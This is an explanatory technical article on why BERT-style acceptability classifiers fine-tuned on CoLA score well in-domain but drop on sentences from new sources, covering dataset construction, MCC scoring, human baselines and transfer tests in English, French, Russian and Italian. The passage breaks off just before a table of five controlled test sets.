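# Why classifiers fine-tuned on a small acceptability dataset score well but fail on new sentence types

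## Acceptability judgments, fine-tuning and how the classifiers are scored

An acceptability classifier is a program that labels a sentence acceptable if native speakers would judge it a possible sentence of their language, and unacceptable otherwise. Since 2018 researchers have mostly built these classifiers from an *encoder*, a neural network that turns a sentence into vectors (lists of numbers) and has already been trained on large amounts of unlabelled text. They train the encoder further on a few thousand labelled examples, which for English usually come from the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), published in 2018 by three researchers at New York University. The resulting classifiers score well on new sentences from the same sources, but often do worse on sentences from other sources or of types missing from the training examples. This gap matters to linguists who want to know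 how much grammar a network can learn from text, and to engineers because CoLA is one of the standard tests for a new encoder.

### Acceptability, grammaticality and likelihood

Researchers often study what speakers know of their language with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable and one not. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018), which introduced CoLA, opens with "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" and "What was a picture of painted by Betsy?" People with no training in grammar notice that only the first is acceptable. Both questions are about what the picture showed, but in the second, "what" has been moved out of the subject ("a picture of what"), which English grammar does not allow.

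A sentence is grammatical if the rules of some grammar generate it, and acceptable if native speakers judge it to be possible. Noam Chomsky explained the distinction in 1965. *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople* (2024) summarises it: grammaticality concerns a speaker's competence, while acceptability concerns the use of language, so memory limits, intonation and style affect it too. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" follows the English rules for relative clauses (the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, the rat died), yet most people reject it because they lose track halfway through. Linguists nonetheless treat acceptability judgments as their main evidence about grammar. The grammar of the language is therefore the *intended criterion* for a classifier trained on such judgments, meaning the rule its designers want it to apply.

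Likelihood is also different from grammaticality. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table". The verb should be singular, but people often make this mistake when a plural noun comes just before the verb. The sentence therefore almost certainly occurs more often than a grammatical one about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole. This difference matters for encoders because they learn from text written by people, which includes such mistakes.

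### How Warstadt and colleagues built CoLA

A dataset for this task needs unacceptable sentences, and people rarely write those down. Earlier projects generated them automatically, for instance by deleting words from real sentences or by machine-translating sentences into another language and back. Warstadt and colleagues took theirs from the linguistics literature, where authors support their arguments with example sentences and mark the unacceptable ones. Each unacceptable example usually closely resembles an acceptable one and is unacceptable for a single identifiable reason.

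The corpus contains 10,657 sentences from 23 publications, 70.5% of them acceptable. Over two fifths of the sentences come from three works: an undergraduate syntax textbook by Kim and Sells (1,965 sentences), Beth Levin's reference work on English verbs (1,459), and John Ross's 1967 dissertation on which parts of a sentence a question word can move out of (1,029). The share of acceptable sentences ranges from 57.1% in an article on relative clauses to 84.5% in an introductory textbook.

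The unacceptable sentences break rules of word form ("Maryann should leaving"), sentence structure ("What did Bill buy potatoes and?") or meaning ("Kim persuaded it to rain"). Warstadt and colleagues removed four other kinds by hand. They removed sentences like "Bill fell off the ladder in an hour" because readers need knowledge of the world to see what is odd about them. "He loves John" is acceptable but cannot mean that John loves himself, and they removed sentences like it because there is no simple way to make a classifier consider only that reading. They excluded violations of schoolbook rules, such as the ban on ending a sentence with a preposition, because speakers learn those rules through explicit teaching. They also excluded sentences with impossible words ("This train is arrivable") because the vocabularies of typical models at the time would not contain those words.

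Fewer than 3% of the examples carried an in-between mark, and Warstadt and colleagues either dropped these or counted them as unacceptable. They also turned fragments into full sentences and replaced rare words with common ones that behave the same way grammatically. For example, "That new handle unscrews easily" became "That new handle detaches easily".

They then divided the sentences into two groups by publication. Seventeen publications form the *in-domain* part, with 8,551 sentences for training, 527 for development (choosing settings and comparing versions) and 530 for the final test. The other six, a textbook and five specialised works on the passive, relative clauses, predication and two kinds of ellipsis, form the *out-of-domain* part. They supply 516 sentences for development and 533 for testing, but none for training. This split is meant to distinguish two failures. A classifier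 that has memorised its training sentences should do badly on both parts, while one that has specialised in the topics and conventions of the 17 publications should do badly mainly on the out-of-domain part.

The mix of *constructions* (types of sentence structure, such as passives, embedded questions and relative clauses) reflects what linguists like to write about. Over 40% of the development sentences contain a verb with an unusual set of arguments, as in the passive, and most other types appear in 10 to 20%. Warstadt and colleagues did not try to balance the corpus further because linguists have not agreed on a list of key phenomena.

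### Fine-tuning step by step

BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, set the pattern for later encoders. Its pretraining hides 15% of the words in a text and trains the network to predict them from the remaining words, which requires no human labelling. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights (the numbers that determine what the network computes) and continues training on labelled sentences.

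A tokenizer splits the CoLA sentence "The book was written by John." into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and adds a special marker at the start. The encoder assigns each token a vector and passes the vectors through a series of layers. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. In every layer, each token's vector takes in information from the other tokens' vectors, so the final vector for "written" also depends on "was" and "by".

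The classifier needs one vector for the whole sentence. BERT-style classifiers usually take the final vector of the start marker, while many newer ones average the final vectors of all the tokens. BERT's pretraining included a task that trained the marker's vector directly, but ModernBERT, a recent and heavily updated version of BERT, is pretrained without it. *MoganBERT-TR* (2026), on a Turkish encoder of the ModernBERT type, attributes weak scores on a Turkish acceptability dataset to this change. That explanation looks incomplete, because the encoder still scored below an older Turkish BERT when the classifier averaged the token vectors.

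Next comes the output layer, the only new part of the network. It multiplies the sentence vector h by a small table of weights W, adds two constants b, and converts the two resulting numbers into probabilities that sum to 1:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

With a vector of 768 numbers this takes 1,538 new weights, next to some 110 million in the encoder.

The loss then measures how wrong the output was. For CoLA it is normally cross-entropy, as in *Towards Improved Sentence Representations using Token Graphs* (2026). Let y be 1 for an acceptable sentence and 0 for an unacceptable one, and let p now stand for the probability that the network assigns to "acceptable":

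L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the sentence is acceptable and 2.30 if it is not. For each weight, the training program calculates how a small change would affect the average loss over a batch of sentences, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It updates all the weights in both the encoder and the output layer.

With batches of 32, one pass through CoLA's training sentences takes 268 updates, and training recipes from 2026 range from two to twelve passes. Step size matters a good deal when a model with so many weights is trained on so few examples. In *MoganBert-TR*, which used 7,916 training sentences, the shortest training at the smallest step size gave the best result, while a step size 50 times as large left the classifier's predictions uncorrelated with the labels.

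Researchers can also freeze the encoder and train only a small classifier, called a *probe*, on its vectors to see what information they hold. Wang and colleagues trained a probe to separate ordinary sentences from versions with inserted, deleted or shuffled words, and then tested it on CoLA. Warstadt and Bowman (2019), in *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments*, used both methods. They fine-tuned BERT with a single output layer, and trained a small network on top of an older, frozen encoder. A probe's score depends on what the encoder learned in pretraining, whereas a fine-tuned classifier's score also depends on how fine-tuning changed the encoder.

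The loss has no term for grammar, so a classifier can reduce it with any rule that predicts the training labels. Suppose that in some training set every sentence with a question word happened to be unacceptable. A classifier could then label those sentences correctly by rejecting question words. That rule would be a *shortcut*, meaning it uses a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the intended criterion. If the shortcut and the grammar fit the training sentences equally well, which one the classifier learns depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to arrive at one kind of rule rather than another when both fit. Its answers won't show which rule it learned until a *distribution shift*, meaning any systematic difference between the training sentences and later ones, introduces acceptable questions. A *disambiguating test* consists of sentences on which the two rules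 give opposite answers.

### Accuracy and Matthews correlation

Accuracy is the share of sentences that a classifier labels correctly. On CoLA it flatters, because acceptable sentences outnumber unacceptable ones by more than two to one. Warstadt and colleagues therefore also score classifiers by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between predicted and true yes/no labels. It runs from −1 to 1, and unrelated labels give 0 on average. Write TP for acceptable sentences that the classifier accepts, FN for acceptable ones it rejects, TN for unacceptable ones it rejects and FP for unacceptable ones it accepts. Then:

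MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here is a made-up result on 1,000 sentences with CoLA's proportion of labels:

| | Classifier accepts | Classifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 705 acceptable sentences | 660 (TP) | 45 (FN) |
| 295 unacceptable sentences | 120 (FP) | 175 (TN) |

Accuracy is (660 + 175) / 1,000, or 83.5%. The numerator of the MCC is 660 × 175 − 120 × 45 = 110,100. The denominator is the square root of 780 × 705 × 295 × 220, about 188,900, so the MCC is about 0.58. The MCC is more informative here because the classifier identifies only 175 of the 295 unacceptable sentences, or 59%. A program that always answers "acceptable" would reach an accuracy of 70.5% without identifying any of them. Its MCC would be 0 by convention, since the formula gives zero divided by zero.

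Two classifiers with equal accuracy can also differ in MCC. If the same 165 errors occurred at an equal rate in both classes, with 116 among the acceptable sentences and 49 among the unacceptable ones, accuracy would stay at 83.5% but MCC would rise to about 0.64. Published tables usually show MCC multiplied by 100, so 0.58 appears as 58.

### How far people agree with the labels

To see what score one could reasonably expect, Warstadt and colleagues asked five linguistics PhD students, all native speakers of English, to judge 200 sentences, half in-domain and half out-of-domain. On average, a student agreed with CoLA's label 86.1% of the time (an MCC of 0.697). The majority verdict of the five agreed only slightly more often, on 87% of the sentences (an MCC of 0.713).

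The students agreed much more with one another. On average, each matched the group's majority 93% of the time, though this figure is slightly inflated because the majority includes the student's own vote. Much of the disagreement with CoLA therefore comes from the group as a whole differing from the published label, rather than from individual carelessness. Warstadt and colleagues estimate that errors in reading text from the source PDFs affect 1 to 2% of the sentences. They attribute the other eleven or so percentage points of disagreement to missing context and to dialect differences between the source's author and the students.

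The 87% is based on only 200 sentences, so it could be off by about five points either way. Even so, a classifier that reproduced the students' majority judgments exactly would score about 0.71 rather than 1. To score higher, it would have to match the published labels on sentences where the students' majority did not. The labels don't seem to be worse in the out-of-domain part, where the average student agreed with 87.2% of them, compared with 85.0% in-domain. If classifiers do worse on the new sources, noisier labels are unlikely to be the reason.

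### CoLA scores from BERT to 2026

The best classifier in the 2018 paper, which used an encoder from before BERT, reached an MCC of 0.34 on the in-domain test sentences. Scores rose fast once CoLA became one of the nine tasks in GLUE, a benchmark on which researchers then tested nearly every new encoder. By May 2019, the larger version of BERT had scored 60.5 on GLUE's CoLA test, and a system built on BERT and trained on several tasks together had scored 65.4.

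Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured GLUE's human baseline in *Human vs. Muppet*. They gave crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 practice examples, collected five judgments on each of 500 test sentences, and scored the majority vote. On CoLA, the crowdworkers scored 66.4, one point above the best system. Nangia and Bowman consider this a conservative estimate because the PhD students had scored about five points higher. On the sentences where all five crowdworkers agreed, people scored 83.6 and BERT 69.2, which widened BERT's deficit from 5.9 points to 14.4. Part of the near-human score on the full set therefore came from sentences that people also disagree about.

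The same study shows how much BERT depends on labelled examples. It scored 57.6 with 5,000 training sentences, 49.0 with 1,000 and 37.2 with 500. Five hundred sentences were thus enough to reach more than half of the full result. Warstadt and colleagues had seen something similar with their older encoder, which learned much of what it could from CoLA within 300 examples. They concluded that the labels mostly teach a classifier to use grammatical knowledge already present in the encoder.

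More recent papers usually report scores on the development sentences. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) lists them for a range of encoders. The last row of the table below comes from *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026). The figures are MCC times 100, with the number of weights, in millions, in brackets.

| Encoder | Published | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
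| BERT | 2019 | 59.0 (110) | 56.2 (334) |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | 63.6 (125) | 68.0 (355) |
| ModernBERT | 2025 | 65.1 (149) | 71.4 (395) |
| NeoBERT | 2025 | | 66.2 (222) |
| Ettin | 2026 | 66.9 (149) | 71.3 (395) |
| LFM2.5-Encoder | 2026 | 65.5 (230) | 66.8 (355) |
| UltraBERT | 2026 | 65.2 (152) | 71.2 (380) |
| EdgeCoder-31M | 2026 | 64.9 (31) | |

The best encoders now score about 71, level with the PhD students' majority vote, although the students judged only 200 sentences. Top scores have risen slowly, since RoBERTa-large already scored 68.0 in 2019. The gain is clearer among small models, with EdgeCoder-31M scoring well above a BERT more than three times its size.

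Small differences in this table mean little. In the worked example above, catching four more unacceptable sentences raises the MCC by about 0.01, or one point, so the top three scores, which are tenths of a point apart, differ by the equivalent of less than one sentence. The scores also come from different laboratories with different training procedures, which may be why the larger BERT scores lower than the smaller one. Shtopko and colleagues report the best result from a sweep over training settings with a single random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run). Park and colleagues take the best result for each of four seeds and report the median. Both choose their settings using the same sentences on which they report scores, which biases the scores upwards.

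A bigger complication is that a high CoLA score may partly reflect how the encoder was pretrained. EdgeCoder learned mainly by replaced-token detection: a small network swaps some words in a text for plausible alternatives, and the encoder has to tell which words are original. Park and colleagues took an encoder of 150 million weights that had learned by predicting hidden words, and trained it further with replaced-token detection. Its CoLA score rose from 61.6 to 71.5, while its average on the other GLUE tasks changed by half a point. They did not compare it with a copy that received the same amount of extra training on hidden words, but their encoders had generally stopped improving on tasks like those in GLUE by that stage, so more training alone is an unlikely cause. They attribute the rise to the fact that spotting a word that does not belong is the same kind of judgment as spotting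 an unacceptable sentence. They left CoLA out when comparing the two kinds of pretraining because, in their view, its score reflects the pretraining task more than the general quality of the encoder.

### One number for two domains

Nearly all these scores are also limited because they combine results on in-domain and out-of-domain sentences. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) reports "a single performance number" for the two test sets together. Development scores combine them too, since the 1,043 validation sentences in the GLUE copy of CoLA (*Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, 2026) are the 527 in-domain and 516 out-of-domain sentences in one set. *NeoBERT* (2025) acknowledges that researchers have long known GLUE's limitations, but still reports the score because doing so is standard and makes encoders easy to compare.

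Merging the in-domain and out-of-domain test sets can hide a large difference in performance between them. For example, two classifiers might each be tested on 500 in-domain and 500 out-of-domain sentences, with 350 acceptable ones in each half. In each half, classifier A correctly accepts 325 of the acceptable sentences and correctly rejects 90 of the 150 unacceptable ones, for an MCC of 0.58. Classifier B correctly accepts 335 and rejects 110 in-domain, for an MCC of 0.73, but correctly accepts 315 and rejects only 70 out-of-domain, for an MCC of 0.41. Their combined counts are identical, so GLUE's method would give both classifiers 0.58.

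Readers can compute the two numbers for the development sentences. The public download, described in *The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018), keeps the two development sets in separate files and marks every sentence with a code for its source publication.

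## How far scores fall on sentences from new sources

Classifiers usually score lower on sentences from the six CoLA publications missing from their training data than on sentences from the publications they trained on. The size of the drop varies considerably with the model and with which publications are missing. Scores often drop further on material from outside CoLA, but in those tests the labels and the kind of text tend to change along with the source.

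### CoLA's held-out publications

The classifiers in the 2018 paper predate BERT. For most of them, Warstadt and colleagues first trained an encoder to tell real sentences from fakes, which were either the output of a small language model or real sentences with some words shuffled. They then trained a probe on the frozen encoder's vectors with CoLA's labels. The versions differed mainly in the word vectors that went into the encoder. GloVe vectors are the same wherever a word occurs, while context-dependent vectors also reflect the words before it. For comparison, the researchers tested some real-or-fake classifiers on CoLA without training them on it.

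They also tested a language model, a network that predicts each word from the words before it. Their method scores each word by comparing its probability in context with its overall frequency, then gives the sentence the score of its lowest-scoring word. They used CoLA's labels only to set the threshold below which a sentence counts as unacceptable.

| Model | Use of CoLA labels | In-domain MCC | Out-of-domain MCC |
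|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder, context-dependent vectors | training | 0.341 | 0.281 |
| Frozen encoder, GloVe vectors | training | 0.300 | 0.135 |
| Encoder trained on CoLA alone | training | 0.278 | 0.155 |
| Real-or-fake classifier, context-dependent vectors | none | 0.265 | 0.177 |
| Real-or-fake classifier, GloVe vectors | none | 0.302 | 0.063 |
| Language model | threshold | 0.253 | 0.238 |
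| Average PhD student | none | 0.644 | 0.738 |

Warstadt and colleagues conclude that the trained classifiers had partly specialised in the constructions of the training publications. The students' scores support this conclusion. They did better on the new publications, so the classifiers' drop is not simply due to harder sentences, although each human score is based on only 100 sentences. The language model's score hardly changed, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers used labels from the new publications to set its threshold. They fitted the threshold on nine tenths of the test sentences at a time and scored the remaining tenth, whereas the classifiers were given no labels from those publications.

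The classifier with the largest fall in the table, from 0.302 to 0.063, never trained on CoLA's labels, so it could not have specialised in CoLA's training sentences. Its score may have fallen because the violations in the six new publications look less like shuffled words. This may also explain some of the fall for the GloVe classifier that did train on CoLA, since it was built on the same kind of encoder.

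Each test set has about 530 sentences, so the random choice of sentences could produce a difference of about 0.06, like the best model's, but not one of 0.165.

Warstadt and colleagues split CoLA in five other ways to test whether the six publications were unusual. Each time, they drew publications at random from all 23 until they had more than 750 sentences to hold out, then trained 20 classifiers on the rest. The table gives average scores.

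| Held-out publications | Sentences held out | In-domain MCC | Out-of-domain MCC | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: a textbook and five specialised works | 1,049 | 0.348 | 0.223 | 0.125 |
| A handbook and an article on comparatives | 1,139 | 0.357 | 0.195 | 0.162 |
| Six specialised works | 853 | 0.319 | 0.188 | 0.131 |
| A textbook and two specialised works | 1,237 | 0.333 | 0.284 | 0.049 |
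| Another textbook and two specialised works | 789 | 0.243 | 0.267 | −0.024 |
| A third textbook, the handbook and an article on comparatives | 1,539 | 0.349 | 0.285 | 0.064 |

The drop in score averages about 0.08 and disappears in one case, where the classifiers did unusually badly on the familiar publications rather than unusually well on the new ones. In the five new divisions, the drop is small when the held-out works include a general textbook and large when they don't. That would make sense if textbooks mostly cover the same constructions as each other. But there are only six divisions, and the original one has a large drop even though its held-out works include a textbook.

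BERT's score falls by a smaller proportion than those of the 2018 classifiers trained on CoLA, which dropped by between 18% and 55%. Beauchemin and Khoury (2025), in *QFrCoLA*, fine-tuned BERT on CoLA ten times and scored it on the two development sets. Its average MCC was 0.639 in-domain and 0.544 out-of-domain, a drop of 15%. The true drop may be slightly smaller, because they used accuracy on the in-domain sentences to decide when to stop training, which inflates the in-domain score.

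In-domain scores also benefit because test sentences can closely resemble training sentences. Linguists write their examples in sets of similar sentences, and Warstadt and colleagues split entries with an optional word into separate sentences, so "Betsy buttered the toast" and "Betsy buttered at the toast" are two items. A classifier loses this help on any new publication, even one about constructions it already classifies well.

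### English exam questions

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLUE-X*, tested CoLA classifiers on material from outside linguistics. They evaluated 21 models on eight of GLUE's tasks, using new test data for each task. They fine-tuned 19 on GLUE's training sets and prompted the other two, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, with one example of each label. For acceptability, they collected 304,277 items from multiple-choice, fill-in-the-gap questions in high-school English exams. An item counts as acceptable if the gap is filled with the correct answer and unacceptable if it is filled with a wrong one.

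The best model was the large version of ELECTRA, an encoder pretrained by replaced-token detection. Its MCC (×100) fell from 74.3 on CoLA's development sentences to 37.9 on the exam items. RoBERTa-large fell from 69.9 to 20.3, BERT-base from 59.8 to 13.7, and T5-small, one of the weakest, from 43.9 to 6.6. The CoLA figures already include the out-of-domain half of the development set, so these drops are in addition to the drop between in-domain and out-of-domain sentences within CoLA. Models that scored higher on CoLA generally scored higher on the exam items too, but a model's CoLA score is a poor guide to its exam score.

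After reading instructions and a few examples from CoLA, people scored 59.0 on a sample of 1,000 exam items, about seven points lower than Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers scored on CoLA. The comparison is rough because the two groups had different training, but ELECTRA's drop of 36 points is far larger.

The exam items probably don't measure the same thing as CoLA. One of the unacceptable items reads "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't." Each sentence could occur in English, but "yes" conflicts with "isn't". Many CoLA sentences stand alone, so the training data has few examples in which one sentence must be checked against another. The exam also marks some grammatical sentences as wrong because of their meaning. If a question asks for the conjunction in "She was ill, ___ she went to work" and the key gives "but", then "so" is marked wrong, although the resulting sentence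 is grammatical and only its meaning is odd. CoLA leaves out examples whose only fault is an odd meaning. A multiple-choice question also has one right answer and several wrong ones, so the share of acceptable items may be well below CoLA's 70%.

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were prompted with just two labelled examples, so they can hardly have specialised in CoLA's 17 publications. Yet GPT-3's score fell from 50.1 to 27.3 and GPT-3.5's from 55.0 to 30.8. These losses of about 45% are close to ELECTRA's 49%, so much of the fall seems to come from the exam items and not from training on CoLA. This is compatible with the conclusion of Yang and colleagues, who measured how much each pair of training and test sets differed in vocabulary and in the vectors an encoder gives the sentences. They attribute the poor results on acceptability to its training and test sets differing the most.

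ELECTRA beats RoBERTa-large by four points on CoLA and by almost 18 on the exam items. Its pretraining may explain this too, because a wrong answer in the gap resembles the swapped words that ELECTRA was trained to detect.

Yang and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with two other training methods, but only on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the comparison does not show which method transfers best for acceptability.

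### From Quebec French to the French of France

Beauchemin and Khoury's corpus, QFrCoLA, has 25,153 in-domain sentences from an online guide published by Quebec's government language office. Its 2,675 out-of-domain sentences come from the Académie française's column on what to say and what not to say. Both sources give paired examples of correct and incorrect usage.

Beauchemin and Khoury's best classifier, a French BERT-type encoder, fell from 82.9% accuracy on the test set to 62.7% on sentences from new sources. Its MCC fell from 0.578 to 0.286. They report these falls as nearly 22% in accuracy and nearly 50% in MCC, but the accuracy figure is in percentage points and is measured from the development score of 84.5%.

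The share of acceptable sentences fell as well, from 69.5% to 53.9%. A program that always answers "acceptable" would thus lose almost 16 points of accuracy without any change in its behaviour. It is tempting to conclude that most of the classifier's loss has the same cause, but the two scores can be used to check this. Let π be the share of acceptable sentences in a test set, a the share of these that the classifier accepts, r the share of unacceptable sentences that it rejects, and m the share of all sentences that it accepts. Then:

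accuracy = πa + (1 − π)r

MCC = (a + r − 1) × √[π(1 − π) / (m(1 − m))]

The in-domain scores imply that the classifier accepted 93% to 97% of the acceptable sentences and rejected 50% to 60% of the unacceptable ones. If those rates had held while the share of acceptable sentences, π, fell to 0.539, accuracy would have dropped to between 76% and 78%, and MCC to between 0.55 and 0.57. The change in label balance therefore explains five to seven of the 20 points lost in accuracy, and at most a tenth of the fall in MCC.

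Most of the loss must come from changes in how often the classifier judges each kind of sentence correctly. The out-of-domain scores fit a classifier that still accepts about 95% of the acceptable sentences but now rejects only a quarter of the unacceptable ones. They would also fit one that rejects half of the acceptable sentences, but nothing in its in-domain behaviour suggests this. It is more likely that the classifier accepted most of the sentences the Académie objects to.

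Two differences between the sources could help explain this. First, usage differs between Quebec and France. Beauchemin and Khoury give the example of the feminine of *auteur* (author), for which Quebec's office accepts both *autrice* and *auteure* and the Académie only *auteure*. Second, the sources cover different topics. The Académie sorts its advice into new words and borrowings from English, wrong uses, and stretched meanings, whereas over 40% of the Quebec sentences illustrate word forms. But the change in topics is not enough to explain the drop. Borrowings from English were already the hardest category in-domain, with an MCC of 0.506, so even if every new sentence had been of that type, and no harder than the Quebec examples, the expected score would be about 0.5, not 0.29.

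The labels in both sources reflect what an institution recommends, not what native speakers find possible, and CoLA left out this kind of rule for that reason. A phrase the Académie rejects may be common in France and in the text the encoder learned from. A classifier that accepts it could be right about acceptability and still be scored as wrong.

### Machine-written Russian and rated Italian

On the Russian corpus *RuCoLA*, the best classifiers' scores barely fall on out-of-domain sentences. Mikhailov, Shamardina and colleagues (2022) took 9,837 in-domain sentences from linguistics publications and school exam tasks. The out-of-domain part has 3,608 sentences generated by nine translation and paraphrasing programs, each judged by three to five crowdworkers. They wanted a classifier that could filter the output of such programs.

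| Model | Weights (millions) | In-domain MCC | Out-of-domain MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ruRoBERTa | 355 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| RemBERT | 575 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| ruBERT | 178 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| ruT5 | 222 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| XLM-R | 278 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| People | | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Mikhailov and colleagues suggest that smaller models rely more on surface cues, which transfer poorly. Their results do not quite fit this explanation, since ruBERT is the smallest model in the table and its score did not fall. ruT5 and XLM-R both had low scores to begin with.

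The steady score of ruRoBERTa is not good evidence that it learned a general criterion, because the new test was easier. Sentences that break rules of meaning make up 40% of the unacceptable in-domain sentences but only 12% of those in the machine-written part, where they are replaced by what the researchers call hallucinations, such as nonsense, pointless repetition and half-finished translations. The model caught only 37% of the errors of meaning but 63% of the hallucinations. At its catch rates for each type of error, it would reject about 53% of the unacceptable in-domain sentences and 60% of the machine-written ones. Human scores also rose, by 0.10, so ruRoBERTa's deficit relative to people grew from 0.04 to 0.14.

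Another of their experiments suggests that judging the machine-written sentences takes less knowledge of Russian grammar. They fine-tuned multilingual encoders on the English or Italian corpus and tested them on the Russian one. These classifiers did no better on sentences from Russian linguistics than a simple model based only on which words and short word sequences occur, but on the machine-written sentences they did as well as classifiers trained on Russian.

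The Italian result is at the other extreme. In *Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Acceptability Judgments with the Italian CoLA corpus*, Trotta, Guarasci and colleagues (2021) trained an Italian BERT on sentences from linguistics publications, where it reached an MCC of 0.603. It reached 0.198 on a set of 1,683 sentences from psycholinguistic experiments, part of which they kept for the final test. Volunteers had rated those sentences from 1 to 7, and Trotta and colleagues counted an average of 3.5 or more as acceptable, so a sentence could count as acceptable even if its average was slightly below the midpoint of 4, on the side of rejection. The new sentences are also longer, averaging 10 words instead of 6, and cover other constructions. Many come from templates, and only 66% are acceptable, compared with 84.5% of the linguistics examples. Trotta and colleagues list most of these differences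 as likely reasons for the low score.

Results for other languages add little evidence. The new Japanese sentences come from a specialist journal and tend to involve more complex constructions. Beauchemin and Khoury's BERT classifier scored close to zero on both parts of the Japanese test set (0.04 and 0.07), so its score had little room to fall. A multilingual encoder that they trained on eight languages together scored slightly higher on the journal sentences (0.33) than on the familiar ones (0.26), but its scores varied by about 0.06 from run to run. Their Chinese test set came from the same sources as the training sentences, so it does not measure transfer to new ones.

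### Four things a fall can mean

A classifier can score lower on a new source because the source has new constructions, a different balance of labels, different labelling standards or harder text. Most of these tests changed several of these factors at once.

| Test | Best-documented classifier | MCC, old and new source | What changed besides the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | BERT | 0.64, 0.54 | Very little: 69.3% and 68.6% acceptable, linguists' labels in both |
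| GLUE-X | ELECTRA-large | 0.74, 0.38 | Exam answer keys, items of several sentences |
| QFrCoLA | French BERT-type encoder | 0.58, 0.29 | 69.5% and 53.9% acceptable, norms of another country |
| RuCoLA | ruRoBERTa | 0.53, 0.53 | 74.5% and 64.6% acceptable, crowd labels, machine-written text |
| Italian | Italian BERT | 0.60, 0.20 | 84.5% and 66.0% acceptable, averaged ratings, longer sentences |

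**New constructions** are what most researchers mean when they say that a classifier fails to generalise. CoLA's own split gives the cleanest evidence of this, because the balance of acceptable and unacceptable sentences and the type of label stay nearly the same, and people do no worse on the new part. BERT's score falls by about 0.1 on this split, the smallest drop among the tests that show one. Unfamiliar grammar may not explain all of that drop, since a new publication also brings another author's vocabulary and habits, and the training set no longer contains close relatives of the test sentences. To isolate the effect of constructions, an experimenter has to withhold one construction from training and leave the rest of the material unchanged.

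A change in the **balance of labels** affects accuracy much more than MCC. It changed the French classifier's MCC by at most 0.03, and the same calculation predicts no fall for the Italian classifier. This explanation is also the easiest to rule out. Researchers can separately report the shares of acceptable and unacceptable sentences that the classifier labels correctly, or draw a sample from the new source that has the old balance.

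**Labelling standards** are harder to deal with, because nothing in a classifier's input shows that the standard has changed. If an answer key or an academy rejects sentences that native speakers accept, even a perfect classifier of acceptability would lose marks. One remedy is to have the same people judge sentences from both sources under the same instructions, then score the classifier against their judgments. The CoLA students judged sentences from both parts of the corpus, and they agreed with the published labels slightly more often on sentences from the new publications. There is no such check for the two French sources.

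**Harder text** lowers scores even when the grammar is familiar and the labels are sound, for instance because sentences are long or the error is subtle. The usual yardstick is how well people do on the same sentences. By that measure, the machine-written Russian was easier and the exam items somewhat harder. A second yardstick is how well a model does with little or no training on the old labels, and on the exam items it suggests that the difficulty lies largely in the test. Some recent benchmarks are hard by design. *M-GATE* (2026), which covers 30 languages, uses items that linguists wrote about grammar that English lacks, and keeps only those that were difficult for current leading models. Because of that selection, a model's lower score there than on MELA, a collection of some 46,000 judgments in ten languages, does not measure how well it generalises.

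## Whether learning some constructions carries over to others

Training on some constructions helps a classifier judge others, but the benefit is uneven, and its apparent size depends heavily on the scoring method. Researchers have tested this by sorting the test sentences by construction, generating sentences that differ in a single respect, or leaving one construction out of the training data.

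### BERT's scores by construction

Warstadt and Bowman labelled all 1,043 CoLA development sentences by hand for the constructions they contain. Their scheme has 13 major features divided into 59 minor ones. The major feature "question", for example, includes main-clause questions ("Who are you?"), embedded questions ("I know who you are") and relative clauses ("Bo saw the guy who left"). An average sentence has just over three major features. Warstadt and Bowman fine-tuned the larger BERT on CoLA 20 times, excluded five runs with an MCC of 0, and scored the other 15 separately on the sentences with each feature.

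BERT's average MCC on all of CoLA was 0.582. It did best on the 87 "simple" sentences, such as "John owns the book", which have no modifiers, auxiliaries or unusual arguments. Its score was about average on passives and other sentences in which a verb has an unusual set of arguments. It did much worse on questions. Warstadt and Bowman think this is because most questions contain a long-distance dependency, as in "What do you think I ate?", where "what" is the object of "ate". But BERT's lead over the best 2018 classifier was especially large on some long-distance dependencies, such as the link between "Bo" and "himself" in "Bo tries to love himself". It had almost no lead on sentences with optional modifiers, such as "Sue exercises in the morning".

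BERT's score also fell steadily as sentences got longer, except that it was also low on sentences of one to three words and recovered slightly on the very longest. The effects of length and construction are difficult to separate, since simple sentences are short and questions with embedded clauses must be longer.

Warstadt and Bowman stress that these results are correlations. A sentence can contain a construction that has nothing to do with its label. "Which hat did Mike quip that she never wore?" counts as containing an expression of time because of "never", but it is unacceptable because of how the question is formed. Some constructions also tend to occur together. Embedded questions often come with ellipsis, largely because one of CoLA's sources is an article about sentences like "I saw someone, but I don't know who".

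A low score on a construction may also be due to CoLA's training sentences rather than the encoder. A question, for example, can be unacceptable in many ways, and the training set may have few examples of each. It is unlikely to have too few questions overall, because they make up 21% of the development sentences and Ross's dissertation, one of the largest training sources, is about them.

### Five tests of a single contrast

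Warstadt and colleagues had already run a more controlled test in 2018. They generated five sets of short sentences, each built around one contrast, with vocabulary so simple that they expected most people to make no mistakes. The table gives MCCs for three of their models, all from before BERT. The "best classifier" is the one with the highest score on CoLA itself.

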